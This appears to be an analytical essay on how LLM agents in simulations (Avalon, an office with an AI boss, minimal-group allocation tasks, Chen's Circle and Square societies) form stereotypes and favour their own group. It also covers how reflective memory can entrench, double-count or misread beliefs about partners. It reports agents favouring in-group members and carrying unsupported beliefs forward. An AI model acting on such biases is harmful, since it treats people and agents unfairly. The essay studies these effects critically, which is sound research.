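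Names and list positions can also influence a model. In *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), agents voting to expose a spy picked the first option 43.4 per cent of the time and the second only 6.6 per cent, though those models are now very old. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, found a much smaller name effect over 14,000 games of a simplified version of Mafia, in which Bob did 2.2 percentage points better than Diana. That effect is far too small to explain the difference in Avalon, and it runs in the opposite direction, since Diana came out ahead of Bob there. A preference for the first name on the list might have helped Alice, but it is unlikely to have helped Diana. Ellawela also ran 60 games without memory, which could show whether leaders favour certain names even then, but does not report how often each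 player was included in a team in those games.

The biggest weakness is that all this comes from one tournament. If a coin toss had decided which pair got each of the 253 places, a split at least as uneven as 150 to 103 would come up only about four times in a thousand, but that calculation treats the places as independent, and they were not. A team that completes one mission is an obvious choice for the next, and notes from one game feed into all the later ones. To deal with this problem, Alisch and colleagues ran their world ten times from the same starting point. Conversation narrowed to a few lasting pairs in every run, and some of the same pairs formed again more often than chance would predict. If the Avalon tournament were also run ten times and Alice was the favourite in most of them, her name or position would be the likely cause, whereas a different favourite each time would point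 to chance events early in the tournament.

### Signs of discernment in Avalon

The agents varied the labels they gave each player. For example, they called Bob straightforward 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A note that Bob is subtle when evil is more useful than a note that he is subtle, because it gives the reader something to look for.

However, the agents wrote these notes after learning everyone's role. An agent that has found out Bob was evil can describe ordinary remarks as subtle. Asking for the notes before revealing the roles would show whether the agents noticed any difference on their own.

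Some agents also saw the problem with relying on reputation. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time. Eve wanted to avoid reusing trusted pairs and suggested Bob and Charlie. Bob and Eve had the two lowest reputations, so they stood to gain from this advice, and either might have been evil in that game. Their reasoning was still correct. There was still a difference in inclusions over games 21 to 50 as a whole, but the paper doesn't show whether it shrank after the warnings.

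Memory may have helped the good side. In matched sets of games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games when agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't. The difference could easily be chance, and the agents' notes on their own play may have helped more than their notes on others. But the results don't suggest that carrying beliefs from game to game made the good players easier to fool.

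### Workers who are equally good at everything

In Avalon, nobody can be sure that the players behaved alike. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) removes this doubt, at least for ability, by giving every agent the same 0.8 probability of success at every task. The agents work in a simulated office and have numbers instead of names. In each episode, the program gives every agent a random task from jobs such as data scientist, manager, rehabilitation counsellor and janitor. It announces the results to everyone, and the agents then talk in pairs, in small groups or to the whole office. At the end of each stage, the agents assess one another in writing, and another model turns the assessments into lists of who suits which job.

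Within a single run, the models strongly associated particular agents with particular jobs, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0. Averaged over all runs, the associations were nearly even, so the models had no standing preference for, say, person 3 as a janitor. The associations came from what happened in each run. As a check, Guo and Xu replaced the agents' numbers with profiles giving age, gender and appearance. The averages then became uneven, and a 28-year-old man with glasses, for example, scored 0.52 as a data scientist. This suggests that identifying agents by number had kept out biases from training.

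Guo and Xu call the associations stereotypes, but in the runs with numbers the agents belonged to no groups, so the associations were judgements about individuals.

The contrast between single runs and the average doesn't show that the agents reasoned badly. Coin tosses would produce it too, since any one series of tosses is uneven and many series together are not. How much unevenness should an observer expect here? For an agent with a success rate of 0.8, the probabilities after five tasks are:

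| Successes out of five | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 41.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% |

After five tasks, two identical agents will have different scores 68 per cent of the time, and the scores will differ by at least two 22 per cent of the time. In an office of five such agents, there is about a 66 per cent chance that one has a perfect record while another has failed at least twice. Agents that compare their colleagues at this stage will therefore nearly always find differences in scores to explain.

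A careful observer should only mildly prefer a worker that succeeds at all of its first five tasks to one that succeeds at three. Suppose the observer expects workers to succeed eight times in ten and gives this expectation as much weight as ten tasks already seen. The observer should then estimate the first worker's success rate at 13/15, or 87 per cent, and the second's at 11/15, or 73 per cent. If the workers are identical, this preference should fade as results come in. After 100 tasks each, their observed success rates will usually be within about 11 percentage points of each other.

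But a mild preference can look firm once a model turns it into a list. The agents all see the same announcements, so if each names the worker with the slightly better record, they will all name the same one. Their conversations make agreement even more likely. A high association score may therefore reflect a small difference that they all noticed, and is weak evidence of how confident any agent was.

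### Measuring an association

The main measure in the study is the role stereotyping index:

RSI = (*C*ₘₐₓ / *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ) × ln *N*

Here *C*ₘₐₓ is the score of the highest category, *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the total over all categories, and *N* is the number of categories. If *N* refers to the study's four types of job, the index is 0.35 when the associations are spread evenly and 1.39 when they all fall into one category. The average over all runs was about 0.79, which would mean the highest category had 57 per cent of the total.

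Guo and Xu don't report what the index would be by chance, so that value may not be as high as it sounds. If an agent's colleagues made five job suggestions at random across four categories, the index would average 0.69. With 20 random suggestions, it would be about 0.5. The same value could therefore be a strong result or noise, depending on the number of suggestions used to calculate it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide such a baseline for a related game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. A model fills 40 vacancies, each time choosing among candidates from four fictional groups, and learns immediately whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of success. Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group became in particular types of job, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 2 (all in one type). Fair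 random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84 and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average. The pattern varied between runs about as much as it did between people, so most of it probably came from early results rather than associations with the groups' names. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors.

These scores differ from what chance would produce, but they measure hiring, not belief. When nine in ten hires succeed, a manager can keep hiring from the same group without losing anything or believing that the other groups are worse.

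Guo and Xu also measure beliefs more directly, but this measure is the weakest part of their evidence. One model read the logs and wrote a report on them, and a second judged from this material whether stereotypes had formed. The second model found stereotypes in 99 to 100 per cent of cases for every model family, and confirmation bias in 95 to 99 per cent. Rates this high leave hardly any room for differences between conditions. They may also mean that the scoring models find stereotypes in almost any office conversation. A useful check would be to run these models on logs from agents told that everyone was equally able.

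### When a boss assigns the work

In some runs, Guo and Xu replaced random assignment with an AI boss that could see the full history and decided who did what. Every agent still had a 0.8 probability of success. The role stereotyping index averaged about 0.7 under random assignment and about 0.9 under the boss. A measure of agreement among the agents also rose, from roughly 0.3–0.5 to 0.6–0.8.

A missing chance baseline matters less for this comparison, provided the agents made about as many suggestions in both conditions. The boss's assignments also affect what evidence the agents get. If an early success leads the boss to give person 3 all the data work, person 3 soon has a long record of successful data work and the others have none. The agents then have good evidence for the true belief that person 3 is good at data work, but none for the false belief that person 3 is better at it than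 the others. The boss also started assigning tasks only after a phase of random assignment, so agents in that condition may have had a longer shared history, which could account for part of the increase.

Experiments with people support the idea that selective assignment matters. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai et al. (2022) placed online participants in a fictional city with four groups. In the two conditions closest to Guo and Xu's office, all four groups were helpful 90 per cent of the time and participants heard nothing about them beforehand. The 45 participants whose partners the program picked met each group ten times, and on average estimated the groups' helpfulness at 93, 88, 83 and 76 per cent. The 55 who chose whom to ask went to their favourite group an average of 22 times out of 40. Their average estimates were 86, 67, 57 and 42 per cent, from the group they met most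 to the one they met least.

A larger follow-up with 2,005 participants included people who made no choices and only watched a replay of someone else's choices and results. Their estimates differed between groups even more than those of people who chose for themselves, so the sample was enough to produce the false belief without any feeling of control. The workers in Guo and Xu's office are in much the same position when they watch the boss's assignments.

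Models also make poor use of the chance to collect more evidence. In another version of the hiring game, Wu and colleagues gave each group one type of job at which it was best, with a success rate of 90 per cent, against 85, 80 and 75 per cent for the others. After 40 rounds, the two models they tested identified the best group 26.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. A manager who tried all groups equally often and then picked the one with the best record would be right about a third of the time, since 40 rounds allow only two or three hires per group and job type. With 80 rounds, the manager would be right nearly 40 per cent of the time, but the models stayed at 26.2 per cent.

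Unsupported beliefs can form without written reflections. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked models to choose between two planets 100 times, with a plain list of past choices and results in the prompt. Both planets paid out 25 per cent of the time. At the least random setting, GPT-4.1 chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 per cent of its runs, and DeepSeek did so in 97 per cent. The models nearly always tried planet X first and seldom switched after a failure. Wang and colleagues fitted the choices with the same updating rule as the simple trust score, and found a low learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.22, and a strong tendency to take whichever option currently looked better. Because both planets paid out equally often, the models earned about as much as they would have by alternating, so their winnings gave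 them no reason to switch.

Guo and Xu's agents also had access to the history of events, and Guo and Xu did not compare agents that write reflections with agents that don't. The agents gave their assessments when asked at the end of a stage, so they may not have formed some of these opinions before the question. The boss's assignments are better evidence of a lasting preference, but they too could be based directly on the history. In Avalon, the agents did store their judgements and receive them again. Ellawela's games without memory offer a comparison, but the agents in those games lacked both the record of past games and the notes, so even a clear difference between the two sets of games would not show what the written judgements contributed.

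## When does a belief about individuals become a belief about their group?

The workers in Guo and Xu's office were identified only by number, so their colleagues could form opinions about person 3 but not about a kind of worker. But many agents carry a label, such as a team, a role or the name of the company whose model they run on. Another agent can then generalize from "this agent cheated me" to "agents of that kind cheat".

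Suppose that after Mara's two missed deliveries, the baker gets an offer from Tom, a miller he has never dealt with. By the earlier figures, Mara has about a 96 per cent chance of being unreliable. The chance that Tom is unreliable depends on how alike millers are. If one miller's reliability has nothing to do with another's, Tom's chance stays at 50 per cent. If all millers are equally reliable or unreliable, perhaps because they depend on the same bridge, Tom's chance is also 96 per cent. A baker who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that millers are all alike should put Tom's chance of being unreliable at 59 per cent.

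The baker can't tell from Mara's record which of these is right, because two missed deliveries by one miller are equally likely either way. He would have to deal with several millers to find out. An agent that concludes from Mara's record alone that millers are unreliable has assumed that millers are alike.

The baker could treat Tom coldly for three different reasons. The model may have learned from its training text to favour its own group. The baker may have watched other bakers turn millers away and done the same. The third reason is the only one that involves reflection. The baker's program may have saved the sentence "millers are unreliable" and retrieved it when Tom walked in.

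There is good evidence that language models learn group bias from their training. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are", and found that the models tended to favour the group they spoke for and disparage others, much as people do. In the 2023 version of the paper, they also trained models further on tweets by American partisans, and the models learned the partisans' biases.

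### The minimal-group experiment

Most studies of group bias in agents borrow a design that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced around 1970. The experimenter sorts people into groups on a trivial basis, such as which paintings they prefer or the toss of a coin. Each person divides rewards between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to. People tend to favour their own group, sometimes even when another split would give that group more. Because the participants know nothing about one another's behaviour, any favouritism must come from the grouping itself.

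In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and chose one of 13 columns, each assigning points to two other students. In one set of columns, for example, column 7 gave both students 12 points, and column 1 gave the first student 18 and the second 6. When the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own, so a low column number meant favouritism. The table gives the average column chosen.

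| Price of favouring the first student | Both from own group | One from each group | One from each group, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining 2 points costs the other 4 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Gaining 1 point costs the other 1 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Gaining 4 points costs the other 2 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group at all three levels of loss to the other student, and most strongly when the loss was smallest. Student 32 chose equal points for two members of its own group and for two members of the other group. When the pair had one member from each group, it picked column 1, which awarded 19 points to its groupmate and took 14 from the outsider, and explained that it wanted to support its own group. A preference for low column numbers can't explain the pattern, because the agents chose columns at the other end when the researchers swapped the rows.

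The task was not quite minimal, because the prompt told agents that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Allocations were anonymous, but an agent might still have acted as if members of its group would look after one another.

When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared (last column of the table). Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating humans fairly, learned in training, that applies only when an agent believes its counterpart is human. False notes in an agent's profile or memory about whether its counterparts were human brought the bias back, so stored text can affect how an agent treats a whole group.

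The agents also wrote a reflection after each trial and kept it in memory. Over the all-agent runs, their choices shifted further towards their own group. Wang and colleagues attribute this shift to reflection and memory, but they did not run the task without reflection, so the shift could have another cause.

### What the label contributes

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulation in which 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon, complimented, criticised, gossiped about and cooperated with one another for 500 turns. Each agent kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. When the labels were visible, agents ended up trusting their own group more than the other by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model, but they trusted both groups equally when the labels were hidden.

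The result with hidden labels was almost inevitable, since the agents couldn't know who belonged to which group. With visible labels, the gap kept growing until the end, but it could have grown without the agents becoming more biased. The program raised trust by a fixed amount after every friendly act, so even a small, constant preference would have widened the gap. The agents also had a memory summary that the program updated every 20 turns. They had it in both conditions, so comparing the two doesn't show what the summary contributed.

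A label can affect behaviour even when it is false. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), researchers labelled each agent with a model family and mislabelled some of them. The effect on cooperation came from the label in the prompt, not the model actually running.

### Separating the label from shared history

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tests labels and experience separately. Each of Chen's societies has eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Circle and Square. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The program logs each allocation for the agents involved, with everyone's group beside their name. The agents write no reflections on this raw log.

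Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Chen measures favouritism as the points given to the agent's own side minus the points given to the other, so it ranges from −10 to 10. Chen hid the log, the labels or both to measure what each contributes. The main experiments used fifteen OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and Chen repeated the most important tests on three Claude models.

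The label had a much larger effect when the agent could not keep any points for itself, as in the usual minimal-group task. Under that rule and with no history, the label alone produced favouritism of 6.23 points in GPT-4.1 mini. The figure fell to 1.84 when the agent could keep points. Across the twelve models with a clear label effect, the median dropped from about 6 points to about 2. Wang and colleagues' agents could not keep points either, so their results may overstate how much a bare label matters when giving to others leaves the agent with fewer points.

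History mattered much more once giving was costly. Showing GPT-4.1 mini the log of the ten rounds increased its favouritism by 3.77 points beyond the effect of the label. The increase was between about 3.5 and 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models, and it generally grew with the number of rounds until it levelled off.

Part of this increase may come from agents giving away more points, though. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a history, agents kept less than 3 on nearly all the models. For example, an agent that keeps six points and splits the other four 3–1 shows 2 points of favouritism. If it then gives away all ten in the same proportion, its favouritism rises to 5, although its preference between the groups hasn't changed.

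The history effect also extended to newcomers. Chen added a line to the log announcing that two new agents, one from each group, had joined and had not yet interacted with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect towards them was 3.49 points, almost as large as towards the existing agents. Thirteen of the fifteen models treated newcomers according to their group.

The agents needed group labels to turn beliefs about individuals into a belief about their group. When Chen hid the labels but kept the familiar names, favouritism persisted, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of lasting group bias. But when the same candidates appeared under new names, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models, because the agents had been favouring individuals they recognised by name.

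### Imitation or expectation?

An agent that treats a stranger according to its label may be stereotyping, or it may just be copying what its own group does, without expecting anything of the stranger. To find out which, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripts. The table shows the favouritism that followed for ten of the models, with the labels hidden when the agent made its decision. In the script for the last column, both groups favour their own members, but the insider the agent can choose has been stingy to it and the outsider has been generous.

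| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.73 | 0.93 | −5.61 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.56 | 1.35 | −5.28 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 0.47 | −5.28 | −1.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
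| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly vanished after an even-handed history, and every model favoured the other group after watching its own group do so. Neither a fixed loyalty to one's own group nor a general rise in generosity can explain that reversal. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observed. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

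The reversal alone could also come from a belief about group members. If an agent's own group favours the other side, its groupmates have been ungenerous to it, and it might expect them to continue. Two further results support imitation. When the script showed an agent only its own past favouritism, with no evidence of how anyone else behaved, most models carried on favouring their group, GPT-4.1 mini by 5.07 points. And when Chen moved agents to a different group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. If the agents had simply believed that members of the old group were generous, they would have done the opposite, although the scripted rounds after the move may account for some of the change.

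These effects are weaker evidence for the smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, which fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. In the nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points with every wording Chen tried.

### One agent's record against its group's

In the script with the stingy insider, an individual's record conflicts with its group's. The insider had given the agent between 0 and 2 points out of 10 every time, and the outsider between 8 and 10. In the rest of the log, each group favored its own members, so an agent that judged by category should still have preferred the insider.

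Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider over the stingy insider, by margins from 1.27 points in GPT-4o to 8.85 in GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest favoured the insider, by 0.64 to 4.31 points. So for the stronger models, at least, a clear record of an individual outweighs a judgement about the group. But when Chen displayed the labels beside the candidates, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shifted back towards judging by group.

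Judging the candidates as individuals was easy here because both had behaved consistently for ten rounds and the agent could read every line. It would be harder with a new partner who had made only one or two ambiguous moves. The script also tests whether a bad record can cancel the benefit of belonging to a favoured group, whereas Tom needs a good record to overcome a bad opinion of millers.

Wu and colleagues found that extra information about candidates also weakens group judgements when models generalise from their own experience. In a variant of their hiring game, the model places refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities and is told after each placement whether it worked out. Every refugee is a new person, so a model that relies on earlier results for the same ethnic group is generalising from individuals to the group. Adding each refugee's age and education to the prompt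 reduced the sorting of groups into regions by 0.70 on average, on the same 0 to 2 scale as the hiring game, compared with 0.42 for adding hair colour and tattoo shape. But age and education are categories too, so the models may have started generalising about those instead.

### From a few culprits to the whole group

Chen also used two scripts to test whether an agent extends its belief about a culprit to the rest of the culprit's group. In the betrayal script, two named members of the agent's own group target it for five rounds while the other members go along. In the scandal script, a single member is caught cheating.

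After the betrayal, 12 of the 15 models gave far less to group members who had taken no active part in it. GPT-5.6 Terra's allocation to them fell by 8.8 points. After the scandal, 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater nothing, but favouritism towards the rest of the group moved by less than a point in 14 of the 15. When a member won a prize and shared it, only the two smallest models treated the other members noticeably differently.

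Chen explains this by saying that one act changes a person's reputation, while agents infer a group's norms from repeated behaviour. That is plausible, but the scripts differ in other ways. The betrayal had two culprits instead of one, it hurt the agent directly, and the other members tolerated it, which is itself a reason to think less of them. Changing one feature at a time would show which ones lead agents to blame the whole group.

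It is also unclear whether the betrayed agents concluded that "members of my group cheat". Most kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and did not give more to the other group, or to a neutral third group when there was one, so they may have become less generous to everyone.

When the other group did the harm, the effect was not consistent across models. GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own group rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0. This case is the closest to that of the baker and the millers, but it's a poor test for the strongest models, because many of them already gave every point to their own group and their favouritism could not rise.

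Agents' favouritism towards their group could recover after a betrayal even when their trust in the culprits did not. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group by 2.3 points if nobody had responded to the betrayal, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. In all four cases, the stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing.

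### Does reflection write stereotypes?

None of these experiments directly tests whether reflection turns a judgement about one agent into a judgement about its group. Hu and colleagues measured bias that was already in the models, and Chen scripted the observed behaviour to isolate its effect. Wang and colleagues' agents wrote reflections, but so did all the agents they were compared with.

Chen's results suggest a simpler explanation for the drift that Wang and colleagues observed. Both studies used GPT-4o mini, and in Chen's, a plain list of the model's own past favouritism was enough to produce 4.54 points of further favouritism. Wang and colleagues' agents might therefore have drifted in the same way if their memory had contained only a list of their earlier choices.

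Still, reflection could make the problem worse. Smallville's request for high-level insights may favour "millers are unreliable" over "Mara is unreliable", and when Tom walks in, a search of the baker's memory is more likely to return the sentence about millers. That sentence doesn't show how many millers the baker has met, whereas an agent that reads Chen's log can see that all the bad entries concern one or two names.

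Reflection could also make the distinction clearer than the log does, for example by producing "Mara was unreliable, but I have no experience of other millers". This might help the small models that sided with the category.

Chen's design could settle the question with a few changes. Two sets of agents would receive the same log, in which one member of the other group cheats repeatedly, but only one set would write reflections. Both sets would then meet a stranger with the same group label as the cheater. If the reflecting agents gave the stranger less than the other agents did, the experimenter could edit the sentence saved from their reflections to name only the cheater and see whether the difference disappeared.

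## Why might a stored belief be hard to undo?

Suppose the baker's program has saved "Mara is unreliable". The flood then recedes and Mara delivers on time every week. The saved sentence is now out of date, but it could still affect how the baker treats her. Searches of his memory may keep returning it, and it doesn't show how few events it was based on. The model may count it as additional evidence alongside those events, or use it to interpret whatever Mara does next. The baker may also stop buying from her, so he would have no new deliveries to learn from.

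These are reasons to expect beliefs to persist, not evidence that they do. The calculations are illustrative and use invented numbers.

### Searches can keep a belief recent

Smallville's program measures a memory's recency from when it last retrieved that memory. A stored sentence that it retrieves whenever the baker meets Mara therefore stays recent, while the memory of a routine delivery may not.

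Suppose a search returned "Mara is unreliable" an hour ago, but no search has returned last week's punctual delivery. The model rated the sentence 8 for importance and each delivery 2. The baker's memories span months, so rescaling hardly changes the recency values. Their importance ratings range from 1 to 10, so rescaling turns the 8 into 0.78 and the 2 into 0.11.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval or event | Recency | Importance | Score without relevance |
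|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara is unreliable" | 1 | 0.995 | 0.78 | 1.77 |
| Last week's punctual delivery | 168 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| This morning's punctual delivery | 1 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Relevance can add at most 1 to a score, so last week's delivery could reach no more than 1.54 and would rank below the sentence whatever the question was. If the two had equal importance ratings, the gap would be 0.56, and a closer match in meaning could make up for it.

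Retrieving a belief renews its recency, but this doesn't shield it from fresh contrary evidence. This morning's delivery is as recent as the stored sentence and scores 0.67 lower only because its importance rating is low. Renewal starts to matter a week later, when the delivery's recency has fallen but the sentence's has not. Renewal helps a favourable belief just as much, and it stops when searches no longer return the sentence. After six weeks without a retrieval, the sentence's recency is below 0.01.

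In other memory systems, retrieving a memory may not make it easier to retrieve again. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, stored an outdated answer in four such systems. Retrieving it six times left it no more prominent in later searches than storing it once. But these searches changed nothing in storage, whereas a search in Smallville updates a retrieved memory's time of last retrieval. Any advantage from retrieval therefore depends on how a system measures recency.

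Ranking also matters only when the prompt can't hold every memory. If everything about Mara fits, the model receives the memories of her deliveries whatever their scores.

### A general word hides the number of events

The word "untrustworthy" doesn't record whether it rests on two defections or fifty, but a running tally does. Suppose a partner defects in two of the first three rounds and then cooperates nine times in a row. The tallied defection rate falls from 67 per cent (2 of 3 rounds) to 17 per cent (2 of 12), and the agent can see that its early opinion no longer fits.

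Suppose another partner has defected in 50 of 75 rounds, which is also 67 per cent. After nine cooperations, that partner has defected in 50 of 84 rounds, or 60 per cent. The same sentence would have fairly summarised either partner before the nine cooperations, but afterwards the agent has good reason to trust only the first one.

An agent that has kept only the sentence can't distinguish these cases. It may suspect the first partner for too long or forgive the second too soon, so losing the count doesn't always lead to a grudge. But the word "untrustworthy" may make one more likely. In ordinary English it describes a settled character, and a model that has learned this usage may treat nine good rounds as exceptions.

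A summary can also lose the circumstances. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details over repeated summaries "summarization drift". In Du's example, a user tells an agent once, on the first day, never to call a company's live database directly, and by the third round of summarising the instruction may have disappeared among hundreds of more ordinary exchanges. The flood is a similarly rare detail, since the baker's memory contains one sentence about it and many about flour.

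Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how much summarising hurts performance on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved 76.6 per cent of the test puzzles when its memory held raw records of earlier puzzles. When it had to turn each new record into general lessons, without seeing or changing its earlier lessons, it solved 70.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to information lost in the first summary.

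They also found that lessons tend to lose the conditions under which they apply. In simulated household tasks, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled agents that had to clean the object first. "Mara is unreliable" has the same fault if she was unreliable only while the bridge was closed. These results show that summaries lose useful information, but they don't show how the loss affects an agent's opinion of a partner, because a puzzle has a fixed rule and a correct answer.

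### The same evidence can count twice

Suppose untrustworthy partners defect 60 per cent of the time and trustworthy ones 20 per cent, and an agent at first considers both types equally likely. An untrustworthy partner is three times as likely to defect, so after two defections the odds are 9 to 1 that the partner is untrustworthy.

The agent then writes "this partner is untrustworthy". The sentence is based entirely on the two defections, so it adds no information. But if a later prompt contains both the defections and the sentence, and the model treats the sentence as new evidence of equal weight, the odds become 81 to 1.

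A trustworthy partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 40 per cent, so each cooperation halves the odds. This illustrative table shows how they fall:

| Cooperations since the defections | Odds with the defections counted once | Odds with the reflection counted too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
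| 7 | 0.07 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

The partner needs four cooperations to become more likely trustworthy than not if the agent counts correctly, and seven if it double counts.

Storing more copies of the belief makes the problem worse. Smallville prompts the model for five insights, so two missed deliveries could also produce "Mara breaks her promises" and "The baker can't depend on Mara". If the model counted all three sentences and the deliveries as separate evidence, the odds would be 6,561 to 1, and Mara would need 13 cooperations.

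A language model may not combine evidence this way. It may treat three similar sentences as descriptions of the same two events, especially if it also receives the pointers to them. Double counting also doesn't occur if the sentence replaces the events in the prompt. When it does occur, it makes good opinions hard to undo too, since "Mara is reliable" can repeat the evidence of two punctual deliveries.

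*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) presents a method for auditing agents' memories. The auditor looks at earlier interactions to judge whether the history supports a memory, but an explicit rule bars it from counting previously written memories as independent evidence for claims from the same history.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when copies of a wrong answer build up. For each of 190 questions, they stored a wrong answer taken from another question. In one condition, the system also saved a rewritten copy of this answer after each of six retrievals. They then added the same verified correction in every condition, ran 30 more searches without saving anything, and asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the question.

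| | No copies | Six copies |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence of the old answer before the correction (0 to 1) | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Final answers that were correct | 98% | 64–68% |
| Final answers that repeated the old answer | 0% | 20–23% |

Prominence measures how much of the search results the old answer and its copies occupy, with more weight for higher ranks and closer matches. With six copies, prominence was still between 0.65 and 0.67 across the four memory systems after the 30 searches, so the old answer kept its advantage long after the systems had stopped copying it.

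This could have happened without any double counting, because the model may not always have seen the correction. It received at most five records when it answered, and the original and its six copies could fill all five places. Always giving it the correction, with either one copy of the claim or several, would show whether repetition itself makes a claim more persuasive.

Li and colleagues also built the copies into their experiment, and they don't estimate how often copies would build up in normal use. Their correction directly contradicted the old answer, but a punctual delivery by Mara doesn't directly contradict "Mara is unreliable", because unreliable suppliers sometimes deliver on time.

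### A belief can affect how the agent reads new events

If Mara brings nine sacks of flour when the baker ordered ten, she may have miscounted or cheated him. A model that has just read "Mara is unreliable" is probably more likely to write that she cheated him, and the program could then save that claim as an observation.

The baker can reasonably use what he knows about Mara to guess why a sack is missing. But he is mistaken if he then treats the guess as new evidence and lowers his opinion of her again.

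Suppose the same two types of partner are possible, and after two defections the odds are 9 to 1 that the partner is untrustworthy. The partner then alternates between a clear cooperation and an ambiguous act that both types are equally likely to commit. The ambiguous acts should leave the odds unchanged, so after eight rounds, four of them clear cooperations, the odds should be about 0.6 to 1. But if the agent records every ambiguous act as a defection, each pair of rounds multiplies the odds by 3 × ½ = 1.5. After eight rounds the odds are about 46 to 1, so the agent has become more certain that the partner is untrustworthy, although the partner didn't clearly defect in any of those rounds.

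With these two types, the belief tends to strengthen whenever the agent reads more than about 39 per cent of the partner's acts as defections, so it can strengthen even if the agent reads some ambiguous acts correctly.

Most prisoner's dilemma experiments make such errors less likely because the program reports each move as either "cooperate" or "defect". But a suspicious agent can still explain a cooperative move as an attempt to win its trust before a betrayal. Such reinterpretation matters more when agents converse, because much of what an agent records about a partner is then already an interpretation.

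Later reflections can build on these readings. A search may return "Mara is unreliable" and "Mara shortchanged the baker", and the model may conclude that Mara is dishonest. That conclusion cites two stored records, but the only clear failures behind it are two deliveries missed during a flood. Du suggests requiring agents to cite specific events for each reflection, but acknowledges that those events may be unrepresentative.

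Du calls the main danger of reflective memory "self-reinforcing error", in which a false conclusion changes the agent's behaviour so that it never collects the evidence to overturn it. The danger grows the longer the agent runs, because a false reflection could influence thousands of decisions over several weeks. Du's survey bases this argument on how the systems work and gives no measurement of how often such errors occur.

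Zhang and colleagues, again using puzzles, found that GPT-5.4 drew worse lessons from the same new evidence when it could see its earlier lessons. It solved 70.0 per cent of the test puzzles when it wrote each new set of lessons without seeing the earlier ones, and 50.0 per cent when it could see them. In both cases it could add lessons but not change old ones. When it was also allowed to rewrite old lessons, the result fell to 43.2 per cent.

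In another test, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then went through them ten times, updating its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solutions available. With these lessons in the prompt, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Similarly, the baker could reread a month of deliveries together instead of revising his opinion after each one.

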